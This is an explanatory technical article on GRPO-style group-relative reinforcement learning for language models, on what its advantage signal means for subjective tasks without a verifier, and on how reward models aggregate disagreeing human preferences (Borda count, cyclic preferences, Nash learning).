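# Group-relative training on subjective tasks: what "better than the group average" means without a verifier

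## How does a group-relative method turn scores into a training signal?

Group-relative training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces text, some procedure scores it, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more probable. Group-relative methods sample several responses to the same prompt, score them all, and reinforce those that score above the group's average. The best-known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about training a model to solve mathematics problems. GRPO is now a common tool for training models to reason. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which concerns models that call software tools during mathematical work, still uses the 2024 formula for comparing responses.

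Mathematics suits the method because a program can check a final answer against an answer key. Stories, personal advice, style and open-ended reports have no answer key, so the score usually comes from a model that imitates human judgement. The arithmetic is the same, but it is much less clear what the group average measures, whose taste it represents and how much of it is error.

### One training step

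A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt.

A GRPO step starts from one prompt and the policy as it stands. The program samples G responses, which form the group, and a scoring procedure gives each response i a score r_i. The program then converts each score into an advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly the update makes the response more or less likely:

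A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Subtracting the group's mean score means that a response gains probability only if it beats the group's average. The result is then divided by the group's standard deviation, known as spread normalisation, so an advantage of +1 means one standard deviation above that group's average. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantages therefore stay the same if one adds a constant to every score or multiplies all scores by the same positive number. In a group of two responses, the better one always receives +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between their scores.

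Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so if a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, the error gets the same advantage as the sound steps. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer version in which a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this version did better than a single final score.

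The program next adjusts the policy to increase the following objective, where L_i is the length of response i in tokens:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t { min(ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·D }

The symbol ρ stands for the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ raises the objective. If it is negative, lowering ρ does. The clip function limits how much the objective can gain from changing ρ. GRPO takes it from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed at OpenAI (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). If ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 when it is negative. The minimum in the formula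 leaves movement in the wrong direction unclipped, so a harmful change still counts in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

Clipping matters when the program makes several updates from one batch of samples. The DeepSeek researchers made a single update per batch, so the new and old policies were identical at the time of the update, ρ equaled 1, and clipping had no effect.

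The last term, β·D, penalises distance from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. For each token, the program computes x − log(x) − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. The result is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the original work, β was 0.04.

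Many later projects set β to zero, which removes the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) do this to let the policy explore more freely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why removing the penalty is reasonable in mathematics. A reward model, which has learned to score responses, is accurate only on text similar to its training text, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such text. A rule that checks the final answer works equally well on any text. This argument does not carry over to a story or a piece of advice, where the score usually comes from a learned model.

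### Why the group mean replaces a second network

PPO also needs a baseline to subtract, but it gets one by training a second network, the value model, to predict the final score from a partial response. For language models, this takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that training it is awkward because the score normally arrives only at the last token, while the value model must predict it at every token.

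GRPO estimates the baseline by sampling instead of using a value model's prediction. If the policy answers the same question 64 times, the average of the 64 scores is a direct estimate of its current expected score on that question. This requires more samples per prompt and gives only a single baseline for the whole response.

Subtracting a baseline from the scores reduces the random variation of the update from one sample to the next without changing the goal of training. Without a baseline, the update pushes the log-probability of each response in proportion to its score. Subtracting a constant B from every score changes the expected update by −B times the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times the gradient of its log-probability. That sum equals the gradient of the total probability. Since the total probability is always 1, its gradient is zero, and so is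 the change in the expected update.

The group mean is not quite a constant, because it includes the response's own score. Liu and colleagues show that this is harmless, because multiplying (r_i − mean) by G/(G − 1) gives exactly the response's score minus the average score of the other G − 1 responses. "Better than the group average" therefore means the same as "better than the average of the others", and the two margins differ only by a fixed factor.

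### Eight answers, two of them correct

The original GRPO runs sampled 64 responses per question, but smaller groups are also used. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports a run with 8. Suppose a model samples 8 responses to a mathematics question, and a verifier scores them. A verifier is a procedure that checks each response against a fixed standard of correctness, which here is the answer key. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

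If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they must. Vojnovic and Yun divide by G when computing the standard deviation, and these figures do the same. Software that divides by G − 1 would give about +1.62 and −0.54.

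If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Vojnovic and Yun define the resulting 0/0 as zero, while *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator. Either way, the result is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight answers are right, because scores are compared only within the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a GRPO variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and at least one incorrect answer.

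That filter suits scores of 0 and 1. A reward model that outputs decimals will rarely give eight responses exactly the same score, even when they are almost equally good. Normalising by the spread then stretches the small gaps between their scores to the same scale as large ones, whether the gaps come from quality or from scoring error.

### The variant without the division

Liu and colleagues object to this division on other grounds. A question that is very easy or very hard for the policy produces scores that are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0, hence a small standard deviation, and dividing by a small number gives that question extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), keeps the mean and drops the division:

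A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

The effect shows up in groups of eight with different numbers of correct answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |

In a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation doubles the advantages when four answers are correct and roughly triples them when only one is. In a group of 64 with a single correct answer, it multiplies them by about eight. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal, since a rare success on a hard question may deserve the extra weight. But the weighting is a by-product of the formula, and it applies equally to questions the policy almost always answers correctly.

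Dr. GRPO also removes the factor 1/L_i from the objective. With that factor, each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalised a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer, so the policy has less reason to avoid long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the factor favours short ones. To test both changes, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept growing even when the training score had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers on five test sets substantially shorter, while accuracy remained about as high. The experiment removed both factors together, so it does not isolate the effect of spread normalisation, and it used a rule that checks answers to assign scores.

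### Where the scores come from

The GRPO formula does not depend on where the score r_i comes from. The simplest source is a verifier, such as an answer key or a test suite for code, whose standard is fixed before the policy writes anything. A verifier can still be wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) mentions exact-match rules that reject a correct fraction because it is written in an equivalent form.

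In the first GRPO experiments, the DeepSeek researchers scored responses with a trained reward model instead of using a verifier's output directly. They labeled the reward model's training data by checking whether answers were correct, so its scores approximated a verifier's. Training the policy this way on about 144,000 questions raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

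The researchers also compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces every correct answer equally and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO did better, which they credit to its graded rewards and penalties. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the simpler method used the rule and GRPO used the reward model. Later projects often went back to the rule. Liu and colleagues, for instance, gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

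Outside mathematics, reward models usually learn from people's preferences. The model is itself a language model, modified so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, a scalar. People are inconsistent when they assign such numbers directly. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing them two outputs at a time and asking which is better. To turn the choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents as the simple and usual option. If responses a and b have scores s_a and s_b, then

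P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on learning from human feedback, describes the result as a classifier that predicts which of two texts a person prefers. Once trained, the classifier can also score a response on its own.

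The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that responses written by its human labellers averaged zero. GRPO doesn't need this step, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to every score. *DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO's comparison of outputs for the same question as an advantage, because reward models are trained on comparisons of the same kind.

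The argument holds for subtracting the group mean but not for dividing by the group's spread. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the gap between two scores determines how likely the higher-scoring response is to be preferred. A gap of 0.1 gives it a 52.5% chance, close to a coin toss, while a gap of 3 predicts near-agreement that it is better. Dividing by the spread discards this information, so in a group of two, either gap produces advantages of +1 and −1.

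A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate responses in words, scores or verdicts. Liu and colleagues used one for measurement. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a question and a response, and had it return 1 if the response attempted an answer and 0 if it did not, with a brief explanation. On the harder task of spotting self-reflection in long solutions, such a judge misclassified some responses, and they cross-checked it against a list of keywords. Changing what a judge looks for requires only a new prompt, while changing what a reward model looks for requires new preference data. A judge can score one response at a time or compare two. GRPO needs one number per response, so verdicts on pairs must first be converted into win rates or ranks.

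### Tasks without a verifier

A task lacks a verifier when nobody can write a test in advance that separates good responses from bad ones. Fiction, personal advice, rewriting for tone, summaries and long research reports mostly lack one, even if parts of them can be checked. Given the prompt "Write a 500-word story about a ferry captain on her last crossing," a program can count the words and confirm that there is a ferry, but it cannot establish that one ending is more moving than another. Two good answers to "My brother wants to borrow money from me for the third time this year, and I don't want to lose him. What should I say?" might recommend opposite things.

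GRPO runs on both prompts without modification. A reward model or a judge scores eight responses to each prompt. Unless all eight scores are equal, some responses score above the mean, and GRPO makes them more likely.

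## What does "better than the group average" mean when no answer is right?

When a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only correct answers can score above the group's mean. But a story or a piece of advice can score above the mean without being good. Whether it does depends on which other responses the policy sampled and how far apart the scorer sets their scores.

### The same score in two groups

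Suppose a judge gives a story 5 out of 10. If the group's scores are (3, 4, 4, 5), the story is above the mean of 4, so the update makes it more likely. If they are (5, 6, 6, 7), the same score is below the mean of 6, so the update makes the story less likely.

This dependence on the group averages out, provided that the program only subtracts the mean. The policy writes the other responses independently of the story, so their average score is, in expectation, the policy's own expected score on the prompt, μ. Over all the groups in which it could appear, and allowing for its own share in the group mean, a response with score r therefore receives an average advantage of

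E[A | r] = (1 − 1/G)(r − μ)

With groups of four, a story that scores 5 has an average advantage of 0.75 × 0.5, or about +0.38, when the policy's expected score μ is 4.5. If training later raises μ to 6, the same story's average advantage falls to −0.75. The group is a small, noisy sample of what the policy currently writes, so beating the group average means, in expectation, beating the policy's current expected score.

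μ is a constant baseline, so it drops out of the expected update, leaving (1 − 1/G) times the gradient of the expected score. Vojnovic and Yun derive the same factor, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that the learning rate can absorb it. The update is therefore working as intended when a mediocre story gains probability because the others in its group are worse, since shifting probability from worse stories to a mediocre one raises the expected score.

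The argument requires that a response's score not depend on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that do depend on them, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses, which developers add to stop a policy from writing the same thing every time. Each response then affects the others' scores too. An update that raised the group's total score would give that effect a weight of +1. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO without the division by the spread gives it a weight of −1/(G − 1), where G is the number of responses in the group, so GRPO rewards a response for lowering the others' scores.

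In a group of two, a diversity bonus of this kind can cancel out. If a response's score is q(1 + λ·d), where q is its quality, d is the distance in meaning between the two responses, and λ sets the size of the bonus, then the first response's advantage is half of (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λ·d). Two equally good stories therefore both get an advantage of zero, whether they are different or identical. Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts with this score and groups of two, and the number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65. With a corrected formula, which credits each response with the change it causes in the group's mean score, the number was 4.56.

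A score based on how many groupmates a response beats also depends on the group. These win rates average one half in every group, so training cannot raise the average score. It can only push the policy towards responses that beat the ones it currently writes.

### What division by the spread changes

Spread normalisation breaks the link between advantage and expected score, because the divisor changes from group to group and depends partly on the response's own score. Suppose a policy opens its ferry story in one of two ways, each half the time. A conventional opening always leads to a story that scores 5. An experimental opening leads to a 4 in 60% of cases and a 10 in the rest, for an average of 6.4. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so on average an opening's tokens receive the mean advantage of the stories that begin with it.

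| Group size | Average advantage of the conventional opening, mean subtracted | The same, after division by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| 3 | −0.47 | +0.08 |
| 4 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 5 | −0.56 | −0.03 |
| Very large | −0.70 | −0.32 |

The experimental opening receives the same values with the opposite sign. Without division by the group's standard deviation, training favours the experimental opening at every group size, because its expected score is higher. With the division, training favours the conventional opening in groups of two, three and four, and the experimental opening in groups of five. The conventional opening wins 60% of direct comparisons, and in a group of two the division makes a win by one point count as much as a loss by five.

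In very large groups, the standard deviation approaches a fixed value for each prompt. The update on any single prompt then points towards a higher expected score again, but each prompt has its own weight. For right-or-wrong scores, Bay and Yearick draw on earlier work to give the exact objective, which is 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. Moving a question from 5% to 10% correct then counts almost twice as much as moving one from 50% to 55%. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, they calculate that dividing by the standard deviation increases the share of the training signal that falls on problems the model nearly always or almost never solves, from 13.9% to 24.7%.

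Small groups fall short of this limit. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, Bay and Yearick find that a group of eight produces on average only 54% of the large-group update. About two thirds of such groups contain no correct answer, so they contribute nothing.

### From pairwise preference to expected score

Group size affects what training optimises as well as how noisy the training is. Vojnovic and Yun derive the objective for groups of two and for very large groups. With groups of two, where only the sign of the score difference matters, the objective is the probability that a response from the new policy outscores one from the old policy, minus the probability that it scores lower. This matches the preference term in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons against another policy. With very large groups, the objective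 is the gain in expected score over the old policy, divided by the standard deviation of the old policy's scores.

Vojnovic and Yun then look for stationary policies, which further training leaves unchanged. Their analysis ignores clipping but keeps the penalty term, with strength β. If A(o) is the average advantage of response o when the stationary policy itself supplies the rest of the group, every response that this policy still writes satisfies

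π(o) = π_ref(o) / (1 − A(o)/β)

Here π(o) is the response's probability under the trained policy and π_ref(o) its probability under the reference model. Standard preference training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximises the expected score minus a KL penalty. Its solution is

π(o) = π_ref(o) · exp(r(o)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. RLHF multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the raw score. GRPO divides it by an expression that contains the advantage, which depends on everything else the policy writes. The reciprocal appears because GRPO's penalty has the same gradient at a stationary policy as the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's.

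The practical difference shows up in a prompt with two possible responses, a and b. Suppose the reference model writes them equally often, β is 0.04, and a always scores slightly higher.

| Score gap between a and b | Final share of a: RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 98% | 99.96% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.01 predicts that people prefer a to b in 50.25% of comparisons. RLHF mildly favors a, whereas GRPO nearly eliminates b. In groups of two, this happens because GRPO keeps only the sign of the gap. In very large groups, the spread of scores shrinks as the policy concentrates on a, and Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing by a smaller spread is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty. Dropping the division and computing the KL penalty in the usual direction gives a result similar to RLHF's.

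In mathematics, concentrating on the better answer is usually the goal. But when two endings are almost equally good, it makes the policy stop producing one of them over a difference that few readers would notice.

### The same ranking on two scales

In groups larger than two, and in any group when the program doesn't divide by the spread, the advantages depend on the distances between scores. If three responses score 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the middle response falls below it. If they score 1, 5 and 6, the ranking is the same, but the mean is 4 and the middle response is above it. Dividing by the spread doesn't remove this difference, since the middle response gets −0.46 in the first case and +0.46 in the second. The division corrects only for an even stretch of the whole scale, and here only the middle score changed.

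Averaging scores makes sense only if the distances between them are meaningful. A judge that scores stories out of ten has no fixed rule that makes the step from 4 to 5 equal to the step from 8 to 9. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same point about five-point rating scales, on which a 1 is not meaningfully one fifth as good as a 5. GOPO trains on ranks instead, which discards the distances.

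In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one. A response's margin over the group mean is the average of its score gaps with every member of the group, itself included. The response is therefore above average exactly when its odds of being preferred to each of the others, multiplied together, exceed 1.

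Read this way, the two sets of scores describe different reader preferences. With (1, 2, 6), 73% of readers would choose the middle response over the worst and 2% would choose it over the best. With (1, 5, 6), the figures are 98% and 27%. If the reward model has estimated these odds correctly, the middle response reasonably counts as below average in the first group and above average in the second.

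But the odds measure how widely people agree on a choice, not how much better the chosen response is. Suppose 95% of readers prefer a version of the ferry story without a spelling mistake, and 60% prefer a new ending to the old one. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41, so correcting the spelling counts about seven times as much as changing the ending, even if the readers who liked the new ending thought it made the story far better. Whitfill and Slocum note that removing an obvious spelling error and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice can both win nearly every comparison. They add that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair of responses, which isn't enough to show how often people would choose each.

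Whitfill and Slocum prove that better statistics cannot fix this. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. Two developers might agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only those comparisons must select the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

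Another theorem in the same paper shows that two sets of scores express the same preferences over models only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. GRPO can therefore subtract a group's mean without changing the preferences, since this only removes a constant for that prompt. Dividing by the group's spread can change them, because it gives each prompt its own multiplier. If the scores recorded that a medical correction matters a hundred times more than a change of wording, dividing by the spread would erase most of that difference.

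To measure the size of improvements, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, over more than 25,000 pairs. In one example, replacing an error code with a real answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, and in another, a somewhat more informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was valued at 0.13.

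They then trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and with a version that used the stated payments. On new pairs, the payment-based model predicted payments with 56% less squared error. The comparison favours that model because it was trained on payments, but the result does indicate that the payments contain more than noise. Overall, the two models favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without). The payment-based model did better when the responses differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse when they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is a good trade for a medical assistant, but it may not be for fiction, where style is much of what readers value.

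The Bradley–Terry scale is enough to make the average well defined. With it, we can say that a response beats its group on the average log-odds of being preferred, but not that the response is better by an amount anyone cares about.

### Should a failure ever count as above average?

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to reinforcing a bad response just because the others in its group are worse. Their example is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to assess solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The model reads a problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward is 0.5 or 1 for rating the correct solution higher, depending on the margin, −1 for a tie or a small error, and −2 for a large error.

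In one case, the model rated the wrong solution two points higher than the correct one and scored −1. The group's mean score was even lower, at −1.125, so this failure received an advantage of +0.125. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

CoRPO, short for Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization, replaces the group mean with a baseline that cannot fall below a minimum standard:

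baseline = max(R_min, mean(r_1, …, r_G))

When R_min is 0, the failed response above gets −1. Once the group's mean exceeds R_min, the baseline is the group mean, and correct responses are scored against one another. The group mean was the baseline for about 30% of responses early in training and 80% later.

Garg and colleagues trained separate models on coding and on mathematics and tested each on both. These are the models' accuracies in per cent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

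| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

GRPO was slightly better on the kind of task the model had trained on, and CoRPO was slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that CoRPO teaches more general reasoning. But the test sets contained 196 coding problems and 157 mathematics problems, so the largest differences amount to two or three problems and the smallest to a fraction of one, which is too little to settle which baseline is better.

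The expected-gradient argument also weakens the objection. A failed response may gain probability in one group, but it loses probability in groups where the other responses do better, and its average advantage depends on how it compares with the policy's expected score. If that expected score is −1.5, raising the probability of a −1 response is an improvement. Once the policy's expected score passes −1, the same response starts to lose probability, even with no minimum standard. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a 2026 paper on training with faulty verifiers, similarly cautions that a reversed sign in a single group does not imply a reversed change in the model.

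The argument also applies to CoRPO's baseline. While the group mean stays below R_min, the baseline is a constant, and a constant doesn't affect the expected update, so the expected direction is the same as with the group mean. The direction can differ when some group means are above R_min and others are below it, because a response's own score then helps determine which baseline applies.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a simpler fixed standard, with an advantage of +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one. When every answer in a group is wrong, this pushes the policy away from all of them, whereas GRPO provides no training signal. But this advantage is just the original 0-or-1 score doubled, minus 1, so in expectation it too raises the probability of a correct answer.

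Garg and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO's estimate is unbiased across all possible groups. But a group mean that happens to be too low inflates every advantage in that group, and they argue that the resulting updates make the policy settle too early on its existing behaviour. This can happen even when the expected update direction is right, because real training uses a limited number of groups.

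The objection is stronger against the original GRPO, because the expected-gradient argument does not cover division by the spread. If seven responses score −2 and one scores −1, the division gives the least bad response an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer gets among seven wrong ones.

### Who would set the minimum for a poem?

In the CoRPO experiments, the task set the minimum at a score of 0, which separated cases where the model rated the correct solution higher from cases where it did not. Garg and colleagues limit their requirement to tasks with objective correctness, and even there they call the choice of threshold "inherently open", because one is needed when scores are poorly calibrated.

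A poem has no such dividing line, so somebody would have to choose one. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't supply it because the model's zero point is arbitrary. A developer could require 6 out of 10 from a judge, but how hard that is to reach would depend on how harshly the judge scores. The developer could instead use the average score of poems by human writers, much as OpenAI set its reward model's zero point by its labellers' responses. The standard would then depend on which writers the developer picked and whose taste the scorer had learned.

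Garg and colleagues also suggest placing the threshold near the policy's average score on tasks of medium difficulty. That makes the threshold depend on the policy's own performance again, which CoRPO was designed to avoid.

A developer can set the minimum score too high or too low. If the minimum is 6 and eight poems score between 3 and 5, all eight receive negative advantages, and training makes even the poem that scored 5 less likely. If the minimum is 2, it doesn't affect that group, and the poem that scored 5 becomes more likely because it scored better than the others.

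## Whose judgement does the score stand for when readers disagree?

A reward model turns the choices of many people into one score per response. Some of those people like sad endings and others like hopeful ones, but the model is trained only on the prompt, the two responses and which one the rater chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity and the instructions the rater followed are both hidden context.

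Their example is a company's chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority have a little less to read, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

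### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election under this rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. For a set of N responses, the equivalent is a response's average chance of being preferred:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

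A response with more total wins gets a higher score, whichever rivals it beat. Its comparison with itself counts as half a win. The ranking follows total wins because, if we ignore a small penalty on large scores, the best-fitting model predicts win probabilities for each response that add up to the wins raters gave it. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score.

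One case from their proofs works well as three endings to the ferry story:

| Share of readers | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

Among three story endings, 60% of readers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Adding up each ending's win shares gives 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so B gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these percentages puts A 0.15 below B and C 1.17 below B. The fitted model predicts that 46% of readers prefer A to B, although 60% do. If GRPO then samples one story with ending A and one with ending B, it reinforces B and makes A less likely.

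Including ending C changes the outcome. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher, even though nobody's opinion of the two would have changed.

B is a defensible choice, since no reader ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But in the original case, the readers who put A first value it at 10 and B at 3. Averaged over all readers, A is worth 6 and B is worth 2.8. A is the majority's favourite and has the highest average value, but the Borda count favours B. In the Pell Grant example, the majority's choice and the Borda count agree, and the average value favours the minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every preference-learning objective amounts to a collective decision rule, and that the Borda count can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that, like A, beats every other one head-to-head.

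The choice of rule doesn't always matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the reward model ranks responses by their average value if readers' opinions vary around that average in the same way for every response. This is plausible for two competent summaries of the same article, but less so for a conventional story and an experimental one, because the experimental story is likely to divide readers more.

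The Borda count also gives readers a reason to misreport their preferences. A reader who wants A to win can help by claiming to prefer C to B. In the example above, A would come first if slightly more than 10% of all readers did this.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Sometimes no response beats all the others. Suppose a third of readers rank three endings A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every reader is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

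If GRPO scores each ending by its win rate within the group, the ending it favours depends on what the policy currently writes. In these groups of four, two copies of the same ending count as a tie.

| Group | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| A, B, C, C | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| A, B, B, C | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

When A is the policy's most common output, the policy learns to write more of C, which beats A. Once C is common, B scores highest, and once B is common, A does. Training can keep changing the policy without making readers any happier on average.

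A fixed reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, models that score each response separately force preferences to be transitive, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, A must outscore C. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the reward model gives the endings equal scores. But if the training pairs come from a policy that writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the best fit puts C about 0.17 above A and B about 0.17 below A. GRPO would then keep pushing the policy towards C, even once the policy usually wrote C and most readers would prefer B.

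### A mixture that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′)

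This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in a game from which neither player gains by switching alone. Here both players use the same policy. In the circular example, that policy writes each ending a third of the time. Against it, any ending ties with itself, beats one of the other two with probability 2/3 and beats the other with probability 1/3, for an average of one half.

The mixture also responds smoothly to small changes in the readership. Munos and colleagues describe three types of reader, each with one firm preference and no opinion on the other two pairs. In the notation above, the first type prefers A to B, the second B to C and the third C to A. Equal numbers of each type again produce probabilities of 2/3. If the first type falls to 30.3% of readers and the others rise to 34.8% each, the Nash solution is 34.8% A, 34.8% B and 30.3% C, but maximising a reward model's score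 leads to a policy that writes only B. If the first type instead becomes slightly more common than the others, maximising the score leads to a policy that writes only A.

In practice, the program samples one response from the policy in training and another from an opponent. The first response's reward is its estimated probability of beating the second, minus one half. If the opponent is the current policy, training can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Munos and colleagues instead use a blend of the current policy and the reference model, and prove that this converges when the policy is a table of probabilities and the game includes a KL penalty.

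Munos and colleagues tested the method on large neural networks that summarise text, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. A version trained against a blend of itself and a small share of the reference model beat a conventional RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, while a version trained only against itself won 48.9%. They caution that the experiment cannot establish which approach is better, because one learned from a preference model and the other from a reward model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that training against the current policy may be unstable, and proposes a stabilised version.

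A Nash solution does not always protect minorities. In the earlier example with a 60% majority for ending A, A beats every rival, so without a KL penalty the solution is to write A every time, even though the other 40% of readers like A least. In the Pell Grant example, the solution still leaves out the grant, because the preference model records how many people prefer each response, not how much they care. Even when the solution is a mixture, it assigns endings at random, so a reader who loves A may get B unless the policy has learned to write for that reader. The "randomly chosen person" comes from whichever population supplied the comparisons.

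### One travel plan for several people

Some prompts name the people whose wishes conflict. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) study judges that score travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight travellers. One might want quiet places to photograph, another might be unable to hike, and a third might have little time. To give the plan one score, the judge has to estimate how well it suits each person and how much each person's satisfaction should count.

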